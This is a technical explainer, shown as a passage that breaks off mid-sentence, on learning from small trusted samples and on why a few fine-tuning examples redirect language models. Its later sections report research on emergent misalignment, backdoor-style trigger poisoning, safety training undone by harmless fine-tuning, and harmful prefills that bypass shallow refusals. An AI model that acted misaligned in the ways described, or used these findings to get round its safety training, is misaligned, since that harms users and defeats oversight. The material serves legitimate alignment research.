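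Trusted labels help most where the signal strength is zero, and a few may be enough there. Suppose the forum checks five randomly chosen sarcastic comments that were flagged and finds all five harmless. If at least half of such flags were right, the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 32. Since 9% of comments are sarcastic, a random trusted sample needs about 55 comments to include five sarcastic ones. The forum also has to notice that the five have sarcasm in common, or use a method that can detect this from the features. If the trusted set contains no sarcasm, none of these methods can distinguish the reviewers' mistake from a correct rule.

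## What can a trusted sample do when the rest of the data may be arbitrary or hostile?

A small trusted sample can pick the right answer from a list of candidates even when an opponent has written most of the untrusted data. The number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the right answer has to be on the list. That requires enough of the untrusted data to be genuine, and the genuine part to have a structure that the opponent can't hide.

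### When genuine data are in the minority

In the model of Charikar and colleagues, a fraction α of the untrusted points is genuine, the rest may be anything, and *k* further points are verified. Suppose a forum asks its members to rate a new rule from 0 to 100, and fake accounts flood the poll. Half of the ratings lie around 30 and half around 70, with the same spread. Either half could be the members' ratings, with the fake accounts copying their pattern 40 points higher or lower. Both possibilities produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart from the ratings alone, however many there are. If only a fifth of the ratings are genuine, the fake accounts can make four shifted copies, which leaves five equally good explanations.

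This can't happen when most of the ratings are genuine. If 60% are genuine, the median of all ratings must fall between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the genuine ones. If half or fewer are genuine, the forum needs outside information, but it may need very little. When ratings within each cluster vary by only a few points, a single rating of 34 from a verified member is enough to show which cluster is genuine.

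### A short list instead of one answer

In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, an algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues show why such a list can exist even when most of the data are hostile. Their argument uses the fact that every large subset of well-behaved data has nearly the same mean as the whole.

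Suppose a tenth of the data is genuine. An algorithm can search for groups that each contain at least a tenth of all points and are stable, meaning that any part of the group containing at least 0.5% of all points has a mean within a small distance ε of the group's mean. It lists a group if that group shares less than 0.5% of all points with every group already listed, and continues until no more groups qualify. Because the groups are large and overlap so little, the list can't have more than 20 entries. The genuine points also form a stable group, so either they are on the list or they share at least 0.5% of all points with a listed group. In the second case, the mean of the shared points is within ε of both groups' means, so the listed group's mean is within 2ε of the genuine points' mean.

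The opponent can therefore add wrong answers to the list but can't remove the right one. Fake points that resemble the genuine ones barely move the mean, and fake points that would move it a lot form a separate group. In general the list has at most 2/α entries. This search would take exponential time, so Charikar and colleagues give an efficient method that produces a list of length proportional to 1/α.

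A single verified point is sometimes enough to choose the right candidate from the list, even when the data have thousands of dimensions. Suppose each point consists of 10,000 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A verified point then lies about 100 units from the true mean, so it is a poor estimate of that mean. But choosing between two candidates depends only on the point's position along the line joining them, where it is typically off by only about 1 unit. If one candidate is right and the other is 10 units away, the verified point will almost certainly be closer to the right one.

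### The cost of choosing

Candidates that are closer together take more trusted examples to separate. Suppose the forum has *M* candidate classifiers and wants one whose error rate is within ε of the best. It tests all of them on *k* trusted comments and takes the one with the fewest mistakes. This works if every measured error rate is within ε/2 of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays by chance, limits the probability that a given candidate's measured rate is further off than that to $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. The probability that this happens to any of the *M* candidates is at most *M* times as large. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk of failure δ gives

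$$k=\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Far fewer examples are enough if one of the candidates is perfect, because the forum can then reject any candidate that makes a single mistake. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives *k* comments with probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, so $k=\ln(M/\delta)/\varepsilon$ comments are enough. The table shows both numbers for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

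| Candidates | Trusted examples to get within 0.1 of the best | Trusted examples if one candidate is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 3,500 | 170 |
| 1 billion | 4,900 | 240 |

If an opponent doubles the length of the list, the forum needs only about 140 more trusted comments in the harder case. Greater precision requires far more examples, about 212,000 to get within 0.01 of the best of 1,000 candidates. The smaller sample requirement of the easier case also holds, up to a constant factor, when the best candidate is only nearly perfect. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) uses this result to find an accurate classifier in a list of *L* with a number of extra labeled examples proportional to $\log L/\varepsilon$.

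These numbers assume that the forum fixed its candidates before looking at the trusted comments, and that those comments are a random sample of the cases that matter. If the forum keeps adjusting the candidates to do better on the same comments, it is in effect choosing from a much longer list. Some researchers similarly describe post-training as choosing among behaviors that a pretrained model already has.

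The reduction also works in reverse. If a method needs *k* verified points, we can instead run it on random groups of *k* untrusted points. A group is entirely genuine with probability $\alpha^k$, so about $(1/\alpha)^k$ attempts should produce a list that contains a good answer. Therefore, if no short list reliably contains a good answer to a problem, a few verified points can't solve it.

### Why the best answer on the list may be poor

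More trusted points make it easier to identify the best candidate on a list, but they don't make that candidate more accurate. For estimating a mean, the efficient methods up to 2025 had errors of at least about $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ standard deviations. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, attribute this to arguments like the one above, which guarantee only that a listed group contains a fraction α of the genuine points. If α is 10% and the genuine points in the group happen to be the tenth furthest in one direction, their mean is about 1.75 standard deviations from the true mean.

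Chen and colleagues show that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε of the truth, measured in standard deviations. Its length is

$$L=\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

where *O* hides a constant factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee a substantially shorter one. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions. To choose from the list, they compare the candidates in pairs, project the trusted points onto the line between the two, and keep a candidate that wins all its comparisons. This takes about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points, which is proportional to $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^4$.

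The obvious alternative is to ignore the untrusted data and average the trusted points, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them in *d* dimensions. If α is 10%, ε is 0.1 and the unknown constants are set to 1, averaging needs 100 trusted points per dimension and the new method needs about 53,000 in total, so the new method needs fewer only above about 530 dimensions.

It also needs an impractical amount of untrusted data, because the required number of points grows exponentially with *L*. Even with α at 25%, ε at 0.5 and the constants set to 1, the list has about 2,200 candidates, so the untrusted sample would need around $e^{2200}$ points. The result is best read as showing what is possible in principle.

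Chen and colleagues' result also depends on knowing the exact shape of the genuine data, which they assume follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. Charikar and colleagues had proved a much less favorable result for bell-curve data when the learner knows only an upper limit on the spread. With α at 10% and 1,000 dimensions, getting within about 0.3 standard deviations of the true mean even half the time requires at least 300 verified points, however much untrusted data there is. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The untrusted data may still help a lot, since averaging verified points alone would require about 10,000 of them.

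### When one reviewer in a thousand is reliable

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found a setting in which a tiny share of genuine data is enough. Each of many reviewers gives yes-or-no verdicts on *r* randomly chosen items from a collection of *n*. A fraction α of the reviewers is reliable, and each of their verdicts is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The remaining reviewers may conspire. The learner also gets the true values of a few random items. It can then recover nearly all the values if

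$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

If each reviewer gives 10 verdicts and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, more than 1 reviewer in 1,024 must be reliable. If reliable reviewers get 10% of their verdicts wrong, more than about 1 in 357 must be.

The case of two verdicts per reviewer and no mistakes shows how this works. Any pair of items has four possible patterns of yes-or-no verdicts. If more than a quarter of reviewers are reliable, more than a quarter of the verdicts on that pair will show the true pattern. At most three patterns can have a share above a quarter, so the learner can rule out at least one. Ruling out "yes, no", for example, means that if the first item is a yes, the second is too.

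Each item therefore has one value that, if true, would reveal the values of at least half of the other items. The learner guesses that every item has the opposite, less informative value, and checks this guess on the verified items. If the guess is right for all of them, it is probably right for most items. If it is wrong for one, that item has its informative value, which reveals the values of at least half of the rest. The learner then repeats this with the remaining items. The number of verified items needed depends on the accuracy required but not on the size of the collection.

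If exactly one quarter of the reviewers are reliable, the unreliable ones can divide themselves equally among the three false patterns. All four patterns are then equally common, and the dataset doesn't show which one is true.

"Reliable" can also mean belonging to a particular group. Meister and Valiant suggest that a company whose old survey data doesn't record who was a student could still learn what students like by hiring a few students to rate some randomly chosen products.

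However, the number of verified items can be large even though it doesn't depend on *n*. The fast version of the method needs a number that grows as $2^{2r}$, which is about a million for 10 verdicts per reviewer. A slower version needs a number roughly proportional to *r*. Both versions need more than $n^r$ reviewers, so that every possible combination of items gets enough verdicts. With 1,000 products and 10 verdicts per reviewer, that means more than $10^{30}$ reviewers. With three verdicts per reviewer, it still means more than a billion, and an eighth of them would have to be students.

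### Weighting whole sources

Data often come in batches of known origin, such as one per laboratory or contractor. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) use a trusted reference sample to decide how much weight to give each source. They measure a source's distance from the reference sample by searching for the classifier whose error rates on the two differ most. If a contractor labels sarcasm as abuse, a classifier that gets sarcasm right will do well on the trusted comments and badly on the contractor's, so the distance is large.

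Let $d_i$ be the distance of source *i*, $m_i$ its number of examples and $w_i$ its weight. The method chooses weights that add up to 1 and minimize

$$\sum_i w_i d_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}.$$

Minimizing the first part favors sources that resemble the trusted sample, while minimizing the second spreads the weight over many examples, which reduces random error. A very large λ effectively pools all the data, and a λ of zero effectively uses only the trusted sample, which is itself one of the sources. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the trusted sample to test the result.

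In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell positive from negative reviews of an Amazon product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. The average error was 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone. Pooling all the reviews raised it to 31.2%, while using the weights lowered it to 28.9%. Even with good weights, the 95,600 extra reviews reduced the error by only 1.2 points.

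In another experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained classifiers to recognize attributes of animals in photographs. They had one trusted batch of 500 photographs and corrupted up to 59 other batches, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. They tested 85 attributes with six kinds of corruption, for 510 combinations. With 50 of the 59 batches corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the trusted batch alone in 442 combinations and was never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as training on the trusted batch alone in every combination. Taking the median of models trained on each batch worked reasonably well only while most batches were clean.

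These corruptions were crude and usually affected a whole batch, which makes them easy to detect. A more careful attacker could supply data that match the reference sample wherever it has examples. If the trusted comments contain no sarcasm, the distance can't distinguish a contractor who labels sarcasm correctly from one who labels it as abuse. The method's guarantee also covers only average error, so a source can keep its weight while being wrong on very rare inputs. Attackers exploit such inputs when they poison a language model with a secret trigger phrase.

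### When the large dataset adds nothing

If an opponent may have invented every untrusted point without knowing the truth, those points provide no information about it, and the learner has only the trusted sample to learn from. Charikar and colleagues therefore say that untrusted data can't reduce the need for trusted data without some assumption about the untrusted data.

A genuine share is not enough by itself, as Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) show in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*. In their model, the learner knows the probability that each point is corrupt. If the genuine data can follow any distribution within a fixed distance of some center, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is, apart from a constant factor, proportional to

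$$\min_t\left(\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of points whose probability of corruption is at most *t*. With 500 trusted points alone, the expression in brackets is 1/500, or 0.002. Adding a million points that each have a 10% chance of being corrupt raises it to about 0.01, so the learner may as well discard the million. They become useful only if their corruption rate is below about 4.5%.

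The earlier results, in which untrusted data helped even though 90% of them were fake, depend on stronger assumptions about the genuine data. When genuine points vary only a little in each of thousands of directions, fake points that pull the mean far in one direction stand out. Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorem also covers genuine data that vary widely along a single line, where fake points can be hard to tell from genuine ones. The other methods make assumptions too. Meister and Valiant's requires reliable reviewers to agree on the same true values and to judge random items, and source weighting requires some sources to resemble the trusted sample.

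Nobody can confirm from the untrusted data alone that enough of it is genuine. If a checker can recognize genuine points, checking a random sample will estimate their share and produce more trusted data. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) points out that if a task needs *m* genuine points and a share α of the data is genuine, checking a number proportional to *m*/α is always enough, whatever the structure of the data. For example, if 10% of a forum's ratings are genuine, it can find 500 genuine ratings by checking about 5,000.

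## Why can a few examples redirect a pretrained language model?

A few examples can redirect a language model because pretraining has usually taught it the wanted behavior already. Web text includes patient explanations, insults, homework answers and crime fiction, and a model learns to write all of these by learning to predict them. The examples only have to make one of these kinds of text the default, which usually takes far less data than teaching a new skill.

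Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how few examples might be enough. Treat the base model as a mixture of behaviors, where A is the behavior of a helpful assistant and B is everything else. After seeing examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid A)}{P(x_i\mid B)} .$$

Suppose the base model behaves like a helpful assistant one time in a thousand, and each example is four times as likely under A as under B. Five examples make the odds about even, and ten raise them to about 1,000 to 1. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the helpful behavior, much as it did when choosing from a list of candidates.

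Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the formula shows when selection should fail. If A starts with zero probability, no number of examples can raise it. If every example is equally likely under A and B, the odds between them never change.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known evidence for elicitation is LIMA, a model that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight base model on only 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens. They selected 750 of these from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and a creative writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

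On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples. LIMA could hold a conversation over several turns although its training data contained no such conversations, and adding 30 of them greatly improved this ability. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, Zhou and colleagues judged 16 of LIMA's answers acceptable.

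"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. In tests with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers both improved the model's responses, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

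Preference ratings are a weak test of this hypothesis, because they depend partly on style. If fine-tuning changed only the style, LIMA would get good ratings on many everyday questions without being any better at hard ones.

### Which skills need more data

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds up less well on tests with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples. Task performance rose as a power law in the number of examples, so each tenfold increase brought a similar proportional gain. Post-training also made the models better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

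Some skills, such as chess, take more than a thousand examples to teach. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on correct solutions to chess puzzles. It solved 1.6% of the test puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, 28% after 10,000, and 39% after 25,000. Some of the early failures may have come from the answer format, since the model solved no puzzles before this training. But a model that already played well would be unlikely to need thousands of examples just to learn the format.

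The disagreement over LIMA is partly about what counts as "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the word with a number, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{score of }P\text{ with access to }\theta\ \ge\delta\}.$$

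The program can use the model, but its length counts only what it adds. It might contain a prompt, some training examples, or a set of changes to the weights. The model compresses the prompts and examples. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so an example takes very few bits if the model gives each of its tokens high probability.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. On grade-school math problems, the study's base models were between 2.6% and 29.6% accurate. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%. Even longer programs brought no substantial further improvement.

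These numbers help reconcile LIMA with its critics, because a very short program can achieve most of the improvement even if the last few points require a much longer one. SmolLM3, a smaller model, reached its best math score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to either model tested. This may be partly because post-training had included the training data for these math problems.

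The fine-tuning data still could not have taught the math skill without pretraining. The best math score that any program achieved with the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was 67.6% after pretraining, but only 1.1% with random weights.

Finding a short program may still take many trusted examples, because the program's length doesn't include the data used to find it. For example, a 545-byte prompt might be the best of hundreds, and identifying the best one takes labeled test cases. The tasks were also all skills, such as math and translation, so the results don't show how much information it takes to change a model's values.

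Some evidence suggests that making a model's answers safe takes a smaller change than making them correct. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of post-training's effect comes from changes to the last step, in which the model turns its internal features into words. These changes were enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but they didn't reproduce all of post-training's gains in math and truthfulness. The method may partly explain this shortfall, since adjusting only the last step was an inefficient way to improve math scores in the program-length study.

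### Learning from a weaker teacher

If examples mainly select an ability that a model already has, they can work even when some of them are wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the students often became more accurate than their teachers. They called this weak-to-strong generalization, and hoped that people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves in a similar way. But the students usually remained worse than models trained on correct labels, and could pick up their teachers' systematic errors.

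Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied one source of systematic error. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak teacher may rely partly on the background. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of animals on unusual backgrounds in the teacher's labeled data, $\eta_u$ their share in the unlabeled photographs given to the student, and $\eta_t$ their share in the test. With unlimited weak labels, and a student that represents backgrounds very differently from its teacher, the two errors are proportional to

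$$\text{teacher: } p+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,m,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\,m .$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of backgrounds, while $m$ measures how different the two groups of photographs look to the teacher. Let $p$ be 3, $m$ be 50, $\eta_\ell$ be 40% and $\eta_t$ be 50%. The teacher's error is then 3.5. If 40% of the student's photographs also have unusual backgrounds, the student's error is 1. If 10% do, its error is 5.5, which is higher than the teacher's. More weak labels wouldn't help, because the first result already assumes an unlimited number of them.

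The same pattern appeared on four sets of real images. When the teacher had learned from very unbalanced data, giving the student a more balanced set of photographs reduced its gain over the teacher, probably because a balanced set contains more of the photographs that such a teacher labels badly. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. These experiments trained only a classifier on top of frozen image models, so the effect may differ when all of a language model's weights can change.

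Another approach is to remove the weak labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They train the student only on the answers with the highest scores. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels they kept were correct, although the teacher got only 53% of the test questions right. Training on these labels raised the accuracy of a student with 14 billion weights from 79.4% to 87.1%, about the same as the 87.0% it reached with correct labels.

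But the same student reached 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, so the filter added only about one point. In another test, a teacher that solved 4% of a set of competition math problems supplied the labels for a student that initially solved 18.9%. Unfiltered labels raised the student's score to 26.0%, filtered ones to 26.6% and correct ones to 27.4%. If the student were learning the mathematics from the labels, correct ones would evidently have helped much more.

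Filtering still requires trusted data, because the trust function learns from answers already marked right or wrong. On chess puzzles, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time after learning from 100 marked answers, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. For the multiple-choice tests, the marked answers came from a different set of questions, an approach that is useful when the target task has no trusted labels. The function became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

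### Spending a labeling budget

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between buying only good labels and buying many more weak ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this choice on yes-or-no versions of language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a question is right. They priced a good label at one unit and a weak label at a tenth of a unit. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters trained on 8,000 correct labels, which did not count toward the budget.

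The student was the base version of Llama 3 8B. It trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones, and each stage ended when performance on held-out labels stopped improving. The held-out labels did count toward the budget. Mallen and Belrose then varied how much of each budget went to weak labels. On average over five tasks, the best choices were:

- **Up to 64 units:** only weak labels.
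- **From 256 to 512 units:** a mixture of weak and good labels.
- **From 1,024 units:** only good labels.

With a budget of 64 units, a developer can buy 64 good labels or 640 weak ones. The weak labels are the better purchase at this budget, because most of them are right and 64 good labels are too few to change the model much. After enough weak labels, the model has learned nearly all it can from them, including some of their mistakes, and good labels become the better purchase. With a large enough budget, a developer can train the model fully on good labels, so the weak ones no longer help.

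The table gives the highest accuracy for each budget on three of the tasks. The last column is for training in which each question came with two solved examples in the prompt.

| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 units | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 65 units | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 257 units | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| 1,025 units | 30% | 82% | 84% |
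| 4,097 units | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With a budget of 257 units, a 90% share of weak labels means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 140 good ones, so each kind gets about half of the money. At 1,025 units, the best mixture still contained some weak labels, while the best mixture on average over five tasks contained none. But 420 weak labels and 980 good ones would put only about 4% of the money into weak labels, so the two results nearly agree.

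The examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points, with little difference between weak and good labels, even though the quality of the labels used for training mattered a lot. This suggests that the examples in the prompt helped the model recognize the task and taught it little about the answers. Mallen and Belrose also point out that a few dozen or a few hundred labels often improved answers to new questions on unrelated subjects. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned the relevant facts in pretraining.

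Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, but it had already gone through post-training, so it is not a clean comparison with the base models. Still, as models improve, the budget at which good labels alone are the best choice probably falls, at least for knowledge that pretraining covers well.

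The experiment is weaker evidence about behavior that must be extremely reliable. Its tests could not measure accuracy above 99%, and a correction that works 87% of the time would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous action. Each task also had only two possible answers, whereas a model acting on its own can go wrong in many more ways.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

A small set of examples can also make a model worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

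Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, explain this redirection by saying that the examples select a character the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training that made it misaligned. One feature that became stronger was also highly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the bad behavior. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens the villain character and the other behaviors associated with it.

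Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in another model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so scores would be a slow way to teach a model a whole character. They can still be enough to select a character the model has already learned.

If training on a few thousand bad examples can select a character, training on good examples should be able to bring back the old one. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of examples as 200 or "a few hundred", still far fewer than 6,000. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead left a score of 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with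 code.

The recovery was incomplete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of bad behavior had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps (about 720 examples). Wang and colleagues say that their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not show that light fine-tuning can fix every type.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what remained after a much longer correction. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. That rate was still only 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. The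 correction removed nearly all of the misalignment, but what remained appeared mostly when the model answered as if writing code, the setting where it had learned the misalignment.

Differences in answer length can also make a reversal look more impressive than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and the second round of risky advice no longer damaged it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The study used one model and eight test questions, and it did not repeat the experiment with secure code. Still, it shows that "good" examples may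 differ from bad ones in unintended ways that can affect the result.

Some reversals don't use examples of good conduct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, found that training a model to recognize its own writing reduced misalignment from three different bad datasets, all of which had damaged that skill. Training another narrow skill reduced misalignment from two of the datasets but had no effect on misalignment from the third, bad medical advice, which had improved that skill and so left nothing to restore. A quick reversal may therefore depend on undoing a particular side effect of the bad training, and a method that works after one kind of bad data may fail after another.

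### When the examples leave the choice open

Even if a model is capable of the wanted behavior, the trusted examples have to distinguish it from similar behaviors. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary chat and insecure code. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to answer as a Python string.

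The chat examples fit two behaviors equally well: behaving well everywhere, and behaving well except when writing code. By Bayes' rule, each chat example therefore leaves the odds between the two unchanged. The insecure code fits only the second, so it determines which behavior is favored, even though there is four times as much chat data.

LIMA's safety examples were similarly ambiguous. Its 1,000 training examples included 13 harmful or hostile prompts, with answers that refused at least part of the request and explained why. The model then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the intent was implicit. If most of the 13 prompts were openly hostile, they would have fit "refuse requests that sound harmful" about as well as "refuse requests that would do harm". Adding more openly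 hostile examples would not have resolved this ambiguity. Models with different earlier training can also learn different values from identical examples.

A developer therefore needs examples from situations where the competing behaviors would differ. Wang and colleagues, for instance, removed nearly all of the broad misalignment with either secure code or health advice, but the model corrected with secure code was less likely to keep writing insecure code.

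## When does a correction stay on the surface?

A correction stays on the surface when a small change is enough to fit the trusted examples and most of the old behavior remains in the model. Training largely stops once the model fits the examples, so it doesn't remove the old behavior that remains. Shallow and deep corrections can produce the same ordinary answers, so researchers have to train the model further or examine its internal activity to tell them apart.

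### How to measure depth

One test is to train the corrected model a little on something unrelated and see whether the old behavior returns. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using two open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals of harmful requests. They then trained each version on ordinary instructions and helpful answers. In some runs this training could change every weight, while others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a compact set of adjustments to them. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful test requests.

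| Model | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 5,000 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, LoRA | 5,000 harmless examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
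| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When training could change all the weights, 100 harmless examples undid most of the safety training in every model. This training also damaged other abilities. The Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals fell from 63% to 47% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With LoRA, its MMLU score did not fall, and far more of its refusals survived. The harmless examples were also somewhat related to refusal, since they all showed a model doing what it was asked. So the result of this test depends on the further training as well as on the correction.

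Another test measures how quickly a corrected model relearns the old behavior, compared with a model that never had it. If the corrected model needs 20 examples and the other needs 2,000, the correction probably left most of the old behavior in place. Fast relearning proves little without this comparison. Guo and colleagues found that when training on 100 harmless examples had raised a model's rate of unsafe answers, ten refusals were enough to bring it back to 0%. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. They conclude that the model still had what it needed to refuse. But a pretrained model can also learn to refuse from very few examples, and they don't report how many a model without safety training would have needed.

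Researchers can also check whether the internal representations behind a behavior remain. Guo and colleagues converted the activity at each layer of a damaged Llama model into words, as if that layer were the last. On harmful requests, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance words grew more. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that internal signs of harmful content, read from the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, become clearer the longer a harmful reply continues.

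This kind of evidence is hard to interpret. A model has to represent harmful requests as harmful in order to refuse them, so even a deep correction would leave that representation in place. Some interventions also provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing by copying the final layer's activity from the intact model into the damaged one. The only step after that layer is the conversion into words, so copying its activity would remove almost any difference between two models' outputs.

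### Why the first words change most

Fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens a model predicts badly, and in a refusal those are mostly the first few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how little else needs to change. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful test requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had learned from ordinary text how a reply that begins with an apology usually continues, so safety training could get nearly the same result just by making the apology likely.

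The chat versions of both models seem to have learned mostly to change how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues compared their predictions with those of the base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Accordingly, when a reply began with harmful text, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

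Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that after the first few tokens of a refusal, the base model gives each correct next token a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Then the gradient of its predictions with respect to its weights satisfies

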